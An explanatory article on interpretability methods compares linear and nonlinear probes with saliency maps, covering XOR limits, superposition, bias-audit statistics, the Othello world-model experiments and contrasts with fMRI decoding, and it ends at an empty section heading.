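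In some training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, so that arithmetic became rotation, and the linear probe succeeded there too. Saurez and colleagues use this to explain why linear probes usually work on language models. A language model's output scores are a weighted sum, so any information they express must be linearly decodable at the last layer. But the theorem assumes that a linear step can already decode the properties it covers, so it can't show that any particular property is linearly decodable.

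A saliency map can still mark the inputs that matter when a linear probe fails, because gradients pass through the network's nonlinear steps too. It can also highlight a cue that nobody thought to label.

### Four points that no line can separate

The simplest property that defeats a linear probe is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is present. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, and suppose a probe answers "yes" when w₁A + w₂B + c is above zero. To decode the XOR, it would have to meet four conditions:

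| A | B | XOR | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | c ≤ 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ + c > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ + c > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0, so no linear probe can meet all four. A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right, even with more training data. But if the layer has a third activation equal to the product AB, the weighted sum A + B − 2AB equals the XOR.

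Language models seem to have such extra activations surprisingly often. Informal experiments on LLaMA-2-13B used statements that a city was or was not in some country, each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes decoded the XOR of "the name is Alice" and "the statement contains 'not'" almost perfectly, although the model has no obvious use for it. Other XORs are useful. The truth of these statements is one, because a statement is true when either the city is in the country named or the statement contains "not", but not both.

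Models may not do this in general. The experiments used about 1,500 statements of each kind, while each activation vector had 5,120 entries, and the training and test statements were not fully independent. In an attempt to repeat the result with another model and a much larger set of product reviews, probes decoded each feature with over 90% accuracy but their XOR with at most 75%, which a probe can reach just by detecting whether either feature is present. Even where a probe can decode the XOR, the model may represent it only incidentally. If the activations for A differ slightly depending on whether B is present, a probe can use that difference to decode the XOR.

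Such by-products could also mislead probes for simpler features. Suppose one activation encodes A and another encodes the XOR, each as +1 or −1. If B is absent from all the training data, the two activations are always equal, and a probe for A may weight them equally. When B is present, the XOR has the opposite sign to A, so the two terms cancel and the probe is useless. If the XOR activation were only a third as strong, a probe with the smallest weights that fit would also give it a third of the weight. The XOR term would then be a ninth the size of the A term, too small to change the sign of the score, so the probe would still work when B is present. Probes often do transfer to somewhat different data, which suggests that these by-products are usually weak.

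A saliency map can show that an XOR depends on both features. If a network outputs A + B − 2AB, the gradient is (1 − 2B, 1 − 2A), and both entries have size 1 for all four binary inputs. The map would therefore mark A and B equally, just as it would for a network that added them.

### More concepts than activations

A layer can also represent more concepts than it has activations, which researchers call superposition. Each concept has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by that concept's strength. The directions can't all be perpendicular, so concepts interfere with one another.

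For example, take three concepts in a layer with two activations, with directions 120° apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−½, 0.87), a₃ = (−½, −0.87)

A probe along a₁ outputs the strength of concept 1 minus half the combined strength of the other two. Suppose it has to detect whether concept 1 is stronger than 0.7. If only concept 1 is present, at strength 0.6, the probe outputs 0.6. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 0.8, it outputs 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which is lower even though concept 1 is stronger. Tilting the probe to reduce interference from concept 2 increases interference from concept 3.

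A nonlinear decoder can recover the strengths exactly if at most two concepts are present. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, and a vector in the sector between a₁ and a₂ can only be a mixture of those two. The decoder identifies the sector and then solves two equations for the two strengths.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* *Hypothesis?*, distinguish linear representation, in which activations are a weighted sum of concept directions, from linear accessibility, in which linear probes can recover the concepts. Researchers have often treated the two as equivalent. Let m be the number of concepts and k the largest number present at once. A nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) activations, by a classical result from the field of compressed sensing. Garg and colleagues prove that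 linear decoding of every concept, for every possible input, needs at least on the order of

(k²/log k) × log(m/k)

activations, and that on the order of k² log m are enough.

The k² comes from the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. With k concepts present, the total error stays below ε only if each one contributes less than about ε/k. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlaps are about √(log m / d). Setting that overlap equal to ε/k gives d = k² log m / ε². The lower bound is harder to prove because the probe directions can differ from the concept directions. Garg and colleagues also show that adding a constant and an activation function to each probe barely changes the result.

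Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) illustrate the gap in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* with an example of a million concepts, 100 of them present at once. A nonlinear method would need about 920 activations to recover the concepts, and a linear method would need about 20,000. A typical language model has 4,096 per layer. Both estimates set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1, so they only indicate the scale of the difference.

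Most inputs are not the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows that for any fixed set of k concepts with random directions and no other noise, linear decoding succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The requirement now grows with k instead of k². With a million concepts, an error limit of ½ and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives about 3,100 activations when 20 concepts are present at once and about 15,300 when 100 are. The second figure is still far more than 4,096.

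But that guarantee covers a million probes at once, and a researcher usually trains only one. Under the same assumptions, with 100 concepts at full strength and 4,096 activations, the interference on a single probe has a standard deviation of about √(100/4,096) = 0.16. The probe reads about 1 when its concept is present and about 0 when it isn't, so a threshold at ½ is wrong only about 0.07% of the time. A million such probes run on one text would give roughly 700 false alarms alongside the 100 concepts that are present. Superposition therefore makes it hard to list everything a layer represents, but it is a much smaller obstacle to detecting a single common concept.

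Linear probes may miss more when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. If concept 1 always occurs with concept 2 in the training data, a probe for concept 1 may rely partly on concept 2. In artificial data with up to 500 concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that linear probes were 83% accurate on new combinations. Sparse coding, which searches for a small set of directions that reproduces each activation vector, reached 92% with directions learned from the data and about 97% with the true ones. With many more concepts, sparse coding could no longer learn good directions and was less accurate than the probes.

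On eight text-classification tasks with the language model Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and sparse autoencoders 94.6%. The tasks did not hold out combinations of concepts, so these scores don't show how the methods would handle new combinations. In the abstract published in the conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the autoencoders' failures to their fixed encoder, but in an updated version of the paper they mainly blame the directions the autoencoders learn.

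### Unbiased or underpowered?

A probe can also fail because the test set is too small or because few of its examples contain the property. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) describes an auditor who trains a probe to test whether a language model encodes gender. The probe's AUROC is 1.0 on pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", 0.70 on realistic text where about 70% of sentences mention no demographic attribute, and 0.55 on a sample of 100 sentences with even fewer mentions.

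All three results could come from the same model. Let α be the share of sentences that mention the attribute, and let s be the distance between the two groups of activation vectors, in standard deviations. Hai and Li show that the highest possible AUROC is

α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover pairs in which both sentences, only one or neither mentions the attribute. In the last case the probe can only guess. Hai and Li measured values of s between about 8 and 40, which make both values of Φ almost exactly 1. With α = 0.3, the AUROC is then at most about 1 − 0.7²/2 = 0.755, even though the model separates the groups almost perfectly whenever a sentence mentions the attribute. A nonlinear probe faces the same limit, because the other sentences contain nothing to decode.

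The sample size determines whether the auditor can distinguish such a result from chance. For a useless probe tested on 50 sentences from each group, the AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√((50 + 50 + 1)/(12 × 50 × 50)) = 0.058

A one-sided test at the 5% level therefore requires an AUROC of about 0.595. The auditor's 0.55 falls short, but a probe with a true AUROC of 0.60 would also fall short nearly half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, at least about 16% of the 100 sentences must mention the attribute, even if the groups are perfectly separated. With 10,000 sentences, about 1.5% is enough. Below the threshold, Hai and Li recommend reporting the audit as "underpowered", not the model as "unbiased".

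Their formula assumes that both groups are normally distributed with the same spread and that neutral sentences lie halfway between them. It nevertheless predicted how AUROC changed with α in six language models and four kinds of bias, using only the separation measured at α = 1. This calculation tests whether a probe's failure is meaningful, as control tasks do for its success. But it can't rule out that the information is encoded nonlinearly. For example, a linear probe will fail on the XOR of A and B no matter how large the sample is.

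### Vectors that steer a model but resist decoding

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) looked for cases where changing a language model's activations produces the right answer even though no decoder can find that answer in the activations. To make a model name capital cities, for example, Nadaf averaged its activations over 15 prompts that contained worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without any. The difference is called a function vector. Adding a multiple of it to the activations for a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples.

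Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, for 72 combinations. The main decoder was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to the activations of an earlier layer. Nadaf counted decoding as successful if the correct token ranked in the top ten in more than 10% of cases, and steering as successful if it produced the right answer in more than 10%. Steering worked but decoding failed in ten combinations, and the reverse happened in three. For capital cities in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering was 88% accurate and the logit lens was at most 5.6% accurate.

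An MLP probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. For example, when the task was to name a word's first letter, the probe had the right letter in its top ten 91% of the time in one Gemma model, compared with 8% for the logit lens. The probe reached only 35% on a control task with shuffled labels, so it had not just learned which letters were common.

The control task ruled out six other apparent successes, one in each model, all on naming an object's colour. The MLP's top ten contained the right colour 82% to 88% of the time, but it did at least as well on shuffled labels (88% to 99%). A list of ten covers most common colours, whatever the object is. Three of these six cases were among the five that no decoder could read.

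Nadaf interprets function vectors as instructions to carry out a task, not as answers. This would explain why they work best in early layers, long before the logit lens can decode an answer. If so, using the decoders to look for "Paris" in the activations for a prompt about France was the wrong test, because the vector may contain something like "name the capital". A probe trained to identify the task might have succeeded.

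The measurements also favoured steering over decoding. For most tasks, steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, whereas the logit lens had to identify the answer's first token. Some null results may reflect a lack of data. The synonym task had only 88 words, a fifth of them held out, and a probe is very unlikely to produce a synonym that never appeared in its training set. Nadaf also didn't train an ordinary linear probe, so the five cases that the MLP recovered may have been linearly decodable. The study is good evidence that the logit lens can miss how a model is being steered, but it doesn't establish that the information was undecodable.

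### Simple features take up more room

A network can compute two features equally well and still represent one much more strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More*, trained networks to report several features of the same input. A weighted sum of the inputs could compute the simple features, while others required nonlinear steps. The networks learned to report both kinds accurately, but the simple features accounted for more of the variation in the hidden activations. Networks also tended to represent more strongly the features they had learned earlier.

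Suppose one activation is 3s and another is c, where s is a simple feature and c a complex one, each +1 or −1. The network's two outputs recover s and c exactly by multiplying these activations by ⅓ and 1. The features matter equally, but the simple one accounts for 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the variance. Two inputs that differ only in s are 6 apart in activation space, while two that differ only in c are 2 apart. Comparing this network with another by how they group inputs would therefore mostly reflect s.

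A linear probe can in principle correct for this by giving c a larger weight, but the usual penalty on large weights discourages that, and other variation in the activations hides a weak feature more easily than a strong one. For example, a probe would be 99.9% accurate on s and 84% accurate on c if other features added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each activation and the probe had not learned to subtract it. Ranking features by probe accuracy would then confuse how strongly the network represents them with how much they matter.

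The gradients at this layer have the opposite bias. They are ⅓ for the simple feature's activation and 1 for the complex feature's, because a weaker signal needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the outputs. Multiplying each gradient by its activation gives both features a score of size 1, which matches their equal effects. A saliency map at the hidden layer can therefore correct the false impression that complex features are unimportant, as long as it doesn't use the gradient alone.

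### The case for nonlinear probes

An MLP probe can detect an XOR, separate concepts that interfere, and recover answers like those in the network that Saurez and colleagues trained. That network's output step was an MLP, so a nonlinear probe is also closer to how the network used its activations. A nonlinear probe is safer for testing whether a layer leaks private information, because an attacker would not be limited to weighted sums.

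A nonlinear probe's success is weaker evidence about the network than a linear probe's, because a more powerful probe is more likely to have computed the property itself or learned a shortcut, such as the list of common colours. Nonlinear probes therefore need control tasks and a comparison with the same probe trained on the network's input even more than linear probes do.

Changing a probe's labels sometimes helps more than adding hidden layers, as it did when researchers relabelled the Othello stones "mine" and "yours". If an MLP probe succeeds where a linear probe fails, the MLP might be combining a simpler property with others, and that property is worth looking for.

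### The horse and the copyright notice

A probe, linear or nonlinear, can find only properties that the researcher has thought to label. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, showed how a heatmap can help. They compared a deep network with an older kind of classifier, both trained on a standard collection of photographs. The older one used Fisher vectors, which summarise small patterns in an image as a long list of numbers, and classified the image using a weighted sum of those numbers. Both recognised horses about equally well, so their accuracy gave no sign of a problem.

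Lapuschkin and colleagues made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the output score backwards and divides it among the inputs at each step. For the deep network, the maps highlighted the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, many highlighted a corner of the photograph that contained a copyright notice. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried this notice, and the classifier had learned to use it. When the researchers removed the notice, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

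A probe could easily have tested for the notice, but only after someone had spotted it and labelled the photographs that contained it. Even then, a probe might have detected the notice in the deep network's activations too, although that network's heatmaps highlighted the horse. The heatmaps distinguished the two classifiers because they measured influence on the output.

The cue was easy to see in this case for three reasons. The notice occupied a small area away from the horse, so a map that highlighted it immediately looked wrong. A dependence on the camera's colour balance would have had no specific location to highlight. People could also recognise the notice as text, whereas radiologists looking at maps of race predictions could not tell what the highlighted pixels had in common. Finally, the classifier relied on the notice so heavily that it dominated the map.

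The notice was also common. Someone looking at the maps of ten random horse photographs would have an 89% chance of seeing at least one with the notice (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If it had appeared in one photograph in a thousand, the chance would have been 1%. Lapuschkin and colleagues reduced the dependence on luck by computing maps for the whole set and automatically grouping similar ones, which put the photographs with a notice into separate clusters. But grouping only helps if the images contain the cue. The hospital tag that Adebayo and colleagues planted in X-rays left no recognisable trace in the maps of images without it.

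## Can a probe and a saliency map be combined?

An attribution method can explain a probe's score instead of the network's output. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the input the probed property came from, but not whether the network uses the property. To find that out, researchers must also examine how the property affects the output. They have done this most fully in a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello.

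### Heatmaps of a probe's score

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of activations, and each activation depends on the input x:

s(x) = Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ(x) + b

The chain rule gives the derivative with respect to one input feature xᵢ:

∂s/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ

A gradient map of the network's output S has the same form as the probe's map, with ∂S/∂hⱼ in place of wⱼ. The software therefore computes the probe's map with an ordinary backward pass that starts at the probed layer with the probe's weights.

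In the earlier network with inputs a and b, the hidden units compute a + b and a − b, and the output is 2a. A probe for b has weights (½, −½).

| Input | Gradient of the output | Gradient of the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 | ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0 |
| b | 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0 | ½ × 1 − ½ × (−1) = 1 |

Both maps are accurate, although they highlight different inputs.

Computing a heatmap for a probe's score makes the comparison between the two methods fairer, because both then concern the same property. For example, a heatmap of a race probe's score, computed through a disease-detection network, could show which regions of the X-ray made race decodable. This still requires labels to train the probe. The heatmap can also expose a faulty probe, such as a deception probe that only detects an instruction to lie.

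The heatmap can't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds, because its formula leaves out every layer above the probe. Replacing those layers' weights with random numbers would leave the map unchanged. The map can also highlight parts of the input that the probe uses only to cancel noise, which are called suppressor variables.

The choice of attribution method matters only below the probed layer. At the probe's own inputs, the gradient equals w for every example. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out that integrated gradients, SHAP and gradient times input reduce to the same formula there, so comparing them is only a sanity check.

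### How probe training changes the map

Two probes on the same frozen network can make identical predictions but produce very different heatmaps. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) traced this to the softmax function, which turns category scores into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to every category's weights can change the heatmap without changing the predictions.

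Suppose two activations are (2, 1), and the probe's weights are (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". The cat score is 2 and the dog score is 1. Adding (0, 3) to both sets of weights changes the scores to 5 and 4, but the probability of "cat" is still 73%. The second activation, which the original weights used only for "dog", now contributes 3 to the cat score instead of 0, so a heatmap for "cat" will highlight whatever raises that activation.

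Training with a separate sigmoid for each category removes this freedom. On a photograph of a cat, the same change would raise the probability of "dog" from σ(1) = 73% to σ(4) = 98%, which would increase the loss.

Gairola and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on image networks that had learned in different ways, some from labelled photographs and others from unlabelled or captioned ones. They froze each network, trained linear probes to name the category of a photograph, and drew heatmaps of the probes' scores. To test the heatmaps, they joined photographs of different categories into a grid and measured what share of the positive scores for a category fell on the right photograph. In a 2 × 2 grid, an evenly spread map would score 25%. These are the results for ResNet-50 networks with layer-wise relevance propagation:

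| Frozen network | Softmax probe | Sigmoid probe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (captioned images) | 19% | 51% |
| BYOL (unlabelled images) | 48% | 66% |
| MoCov2 (unlabelled images) | 50% | 80% |
| DINO (unlabelled images) | 52% | 92% |

The probe's training loss affected the saliency maps more than the underlying network's training method did. In vision transformers, the sigmoid probes improved localisation by 0.4 to 15.7 percentage points, depending on the network and attribution method, while accuracy changed by at most about one point. Maps made with Grad-CAM or by multiplying the gradient by the input did not improve consistently on ordinary networks.

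Deeper probes also changed the maps. With integrated gradients, replacing a linear probe on DINO with a three-layer B-cos probe raised localisation from 70% to 89% and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. The same change on BYOL raised localisation only from 83% to 85%. B-cos layers scale each unit's output by how closely its input lines up with its weights. Ordinary multilayer probes consistently lowered the grid score on the same photographs.

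Better localisation doesn't prove that a map is more accurate. A softmax probe's cat score can depend on the dog unit, and an accurate map of that score should show it. But only differences between scores affect the prediction, so it is a mistake to explain one score by itself. Subtracting the average score of all categories before computing the map cancels any vector shared by all the categories' weights. A probe for a single yes-or-no property doesn't have this problem, because it has one weight vector and a sigmoid.

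### Tracing a probe's score to words

In language models, researchers often apply a probe to every token and colour each token by its score. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for two texts that differ only in whether the system prompt gives the model a deceptive or honest persona. Any difference in colour between the words they share comes from the context. The colours therefore show at which tokens the model encodes deception, but not which earlier words caused it to.

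*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) introduces TokenScore, which traces a linear probe's score one step back towards the input. Language models move information between positions with attention heads, each of which outputs a weighted sum of vectors from the current and earlier positions. The score of a linear probe trained on these outputs can therefore be split into one term per source token. Suppose the probe has a weight of 2 on an activation of 1.5, of which 1.2 came from "crosses", 0.4 from "bridge" and −0.1 from "the". The three words then receive scores of 2.4, 0.8 and −0.2, which add up to the probe's score of 3.0.

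The probes were trained to identify which of 16 relations linked two names in a text, such as a parent and child or a bridge and the river it crosses. They had five training examples per relation. On four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 67% to 72%.

Popovič and Färber used TokenScore to check whether the probes just recognised typical words. For each relation, they measured how characteristic each word was of its training examples. This measure's correlation with TokenScore was only about 0.1, and between 5% and 8% of the probes' errors closely followed the typical words, so they conclude that such words were not the main influence. However, typical words received almost half of the positive score. "Bridge" may also have scored highly because its vector had absorbed information from the words before it, and the method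 doesn't trace that information back to those words. Popovič and Färber stress that TokenScore explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation.

### Probe scores and the next word

A heatmap for a probe's score and a heatmap for the model's next word can depend on almost separate parts of the network. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report that quotes a toxic message and says what the platform did about it. The model may encode the toxicity and still continue with a harmless word such as "removed". Attribution from that word explains why the model chose it, but not how the model detected the toxicity.

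They approximated the nonlinear steps of the language model Gemma-2-2B with a large set of learned features, so they could trace how features influenced one another. For each prompt, they traced the probe's score and the next token's score back through these features, then removed features and ran the model again.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
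|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Found only from the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Found only from the next token | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Found from both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Removing the features found only in the toxicity probe's trace cut the probe's score by 60% but never changed the next token. Some separation between the two effects was inevitable, because the test excluded features that appeared in both traces. Checking only the next token is also a narrow test, since toxicity could affect later words. Still, the result shows that a detailed, causally tested map of a probe's score may not explain any of the model's immediate output.

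The separation was weaker for truthfulness, and in the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only from the truthfulness probe barely changed its score. In the truth-probe experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, removing the 16 features best aligned with the probe's weights changed 6.1% of answers, while removing 16 features chosen by their contribution to the probe's score, which also takes their activations into account, changed 17.6%. Attributing the probe's score was therefore a better way to find features the model used than looking at the probe's weights alone, though establishing this required an intervention.

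### Heatmaps through chosen channels

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that starts from the network's output instead of a probe. Concept relevance propagation passes scores backwards through the network, as layer-wise relevance propagation does, but only through chosen channels of a hidden layer. For a network that classifies a photograph as "dog", one channel might respond to fur and another to eyes. The method produces a separate heatmap for each channel, and the sum of the heatmap's values measures that channel's contribution to the dog score. To find out what a channel detects, the researchers look at the images for which it contributed most.

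In a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the bird's head. The separate heatmaps showed one channel for red spots and another for black eyes, both on the head, and other channels for dots on the body. The dotted texture was the most relevant feature. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) applies the method to networks that outline or locate objects.

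These heatmaps don't require labels for training a probe, and they address the problem that a saliency map can show a location without identifying a property. But people have to name each channel from example images, and a property may not have its own channel. For example, in the network with inputs a and b, a gradient version of the method gives the two inputs scores of (1, 1) through h₁ and (1, −1) through h₂. Each map makes b look important, but the two effects cancel, so b has no influence on the output. A probe's weights can combine several units into one property, but then the map no longer starts from the network's output.

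### The Othello network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) combined a probe with the network's output by intervening on the property the probe decoded. They trained an eight-layer language model, with 512 activations per layer, on records of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

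The model learned to predict the next move from lists of squares, such as "E3, D6", without ever seeing a board or the rules. One version learned from about 140,000 championship games, with a fifth held out for testing, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the version trained on random moves made an illegal prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained model. The researchers then trained a model without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. On games with that opening, its predictions were illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it could not simply have memorised those games.

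Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. On the model trained on random games, linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of probe on an untrained model was wrong about 25% of the time.

To test whether the model used this board, they kept the probe fixed and adjusted the model's activations by gradient descent until the probe's output showed a different state for one square. They repeated the change in each later layer because those layers could otherwise recover the original board from earlier moves. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's N most likely moves, and counted both the illegal moves in the model's list and the legal moves missing from it.

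The intervention reduced the model's average number of errors relative to the altered board from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model had never encountered a game leading to such a board, so this is strong evidence that its predictions depended on the decoded board and not on a memorised list of games.

### Saliency maps of the inferred board

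An ordinary saliency map of this model would score the earlier moves in the list. Li and colleagues instead scored the squares of the decoded board, in what they called a latent saliency map. For a predicted move p, the score of square s is

Sₛ = P(p) − P(p after changing square s)

If changing the disc on E4 lowered the probability of playing E3 from 0.20 to 0.01, E4 would get a score of 0.19. A square whose disc made no difference would get zero. This method makes the change and runs the remaining layers, whereas testing with concept activation vectors estimates such effects from a derivative.

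In the version trained on random games, the maps highlighted almost exactly the squares that made a move legal. In the version trained on championship games, the maps also highlighted many other squares, as one would expect if that version had learned something about strategy.

Changing one square at a time can still miss a cause. If a move traps discs along two lines, it stays legal when one line is broken, so each disc may receive a low score even though together they make the move legal.

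*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later showed that probes without a hidden layer were enough if the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", the relabelling described earlier. On an occupied square, the disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whose disc it is ("mine" or "yours") and whose turn it is, which helps explain why linear probes did badly with the original labels.

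The new labels also made interventions simpler. Adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, which was about as good as the earlier gradient method. Adding the direction for "empty" to erase a disc cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

Nanda and colleagues also traced the decoded board back to the moves. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares players have used. Each move's contribution pointed nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. The probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones rose from 76.8% before these heads to 98.9% after them.

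The board does not account for every prediction, however. From about the thirtieth move, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than it identified the complete board, and it did so more often as the game went on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use simpler rules once few squares are empty. Interventions late in the game left only 0.112 errors on average, so the board still affected the predictions. But a map made by changing the board would not show any computation that didn't use it.

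## How does decoding an artificial network differ from decoding a brain?

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial network exactly, repeat any run, and change one direction inside a layer while leaving the rest alone. Brain researchers who use fMRI can't do any of these. A linear probe's failure on a network is therefore much stronger evidence against linear decodability than a failure on brain scans. A successful probe needs many of the same controls in both cases, because exact measurements don't show which property a decoder is responding to.

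### A face code that fMRI missed

Macaques have several face patches, small regions of the temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to other objects. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI*, applied pattern decoding both to fMRI scans of these patches and to recordings from single neurons in them. Both kinds of data revealed the angle of the face a monkey was looking at. Only the neurons revealed whose face it was, although those in the patches nearest the front of the brain represented identity very strongly. Only one monkey provided both kinds of data, as the science blogger Neuroskeptic notes in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*

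An earlier analysis, in Dubois's doctoral thesis *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (2013), used 20 photographs showing four men from five angles each. The electrodes could record only two or three neurons at a time, so Dubois pooled neurons from different days and animals. From 159 neurons in AM, the patch furthest forward, a linear classifier identified the man almost perfectly. Two other monkeys viewed the photographs in an fMRI scanner with voxels 1 mm wide, after an injection that roughly tripled the signal-to-noise ratio.

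The fMRI decoder identified the viewpoint better than chance in all the patches tested. In a patch called AL, it confused left profiles with right ones, as the decoder for the neurons did. In AM, it could not identify which man was shown in either monkey. In one monkey, it could identify one of the men from patches further back, which Dubois attributes to that man's photographs being brighter than the others.

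The best explanation for the failure to decode identity was the way neurons cluster. In AL, neurons within 1 mm of each other tended to prefer the same viewpoints but not the same men. Clustering explains the results in AM less well, because both preferences were weakly clustered there but only viewpoint was decodable. Noise alone does not explain the failure, because the signal in one monkey's AM was about as clear as in the other monkey's AL, where viewpoint decoding worked. Identity also did not depend on a smaller share of active neurons than viewpoint did, so that does not explain the failure either.

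Clustering matters because averaging over a voxel mostly cancels out preferences that are randomly mixed among its neurons. If each neuron responds, at random, either one unit more or one unit less to face A than to face B, averaging N neurons leaves a typical difference of 1/√N. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* estimates that a V1 voxel contains 40,000 neurons, which gives a difference of 0.005. Guest and Love, in *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code*, put the number of neurons in a voxel nearer a million, which would give 0.001.

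If the 40,000 neurons instead formed clusters of 400 that shared a preference, the voxel would contain 100 clusters and the difference would be 1/√100 = 0.1, or 20 times larger. Combining voxels with independent noise improves the signal-to-noise ratio by the square root of their number, so making up for a 20-fold loss would take 400 times as many voxels. The patches in the thesis had only 95 to 798 voxels each across both hemispheres.

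*Intelligent information loss* (2015) fits this account. It found that the information in face-patch neurons lay in the pattern of activity across them, with relatively little in their total activity, which is much closer to what a voxel measures.

fMRI does not always fail on faces. *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* reports the opposite result in people, and *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* cites successful decoding from several areas of the human brain. The latter also warns that individual faces differ in many ways, any of which could make decoding succeed. Brightness in the macaque photographs is an example.

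Researchers who record every unit of a network avoid this problem unless they create it by averaging. Méloux and colleagues averaged BERT's vectors over each sentence before probing them. If a layer's vectors depended only on the word, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have the same average, and no probe could distinguish them. But a network researcher can go back to the separate vectors, whereas nobody can recover the activity of single neurons from a voxel.

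### Delay, noise and repeated runs

The blood-oxygen response that fMRI measures can spread millimetres from the active neurons. It starts about two seconds after the neural activity, peaks after five or six seconds and returns to baseline after about ten. Guest and Love point out that fMRI therefore cannot distinguish codes that differ only in precise timing. Ten spikes in a quick burst and ten spikes spread over a second produce roughly the same response. In a language model, every activation belongs to a known layer and token, so a probe can test each one separately.

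Neurons also respond slightly differently each time an animal sees the same picture, so researchers have to repeat their measurements. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* reports 13,500 trials collected over one to two weeks, with at least ten trials per picture, which allows at most 1,350 pictures. An artificial network needs only one run per picture because, once any built-in randomness is turned off, it produces the same activations every time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

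Testing a decoder on new recordings of the same inputs is informative for a brain but not for a network. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, consider a decoder that distinguishes one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. If it works on new recordings of the same two pictures, the brain region must respond differently to them. Even the retina would do so, so a claim about cats and dogs in general requires new pictures. In a network, a second recording is identical to the first, so testing on it would amount to testing on the training data.

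Noise also makes imperfect accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose a decoder distinguishes cats from dogs 75% of the time. In a brain, the errors may come from noise, unrecorded neurons or a real overlap between the two categories. For example, a signal that was exactly +1 for cats and −1 for dogs would give 75% accuracy if the measurement added noise with a standard deviation of 1.5. In a network with every unit recorded, the errors must come from the activations themselves, the labels or the training of the probe.

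### Number of examples

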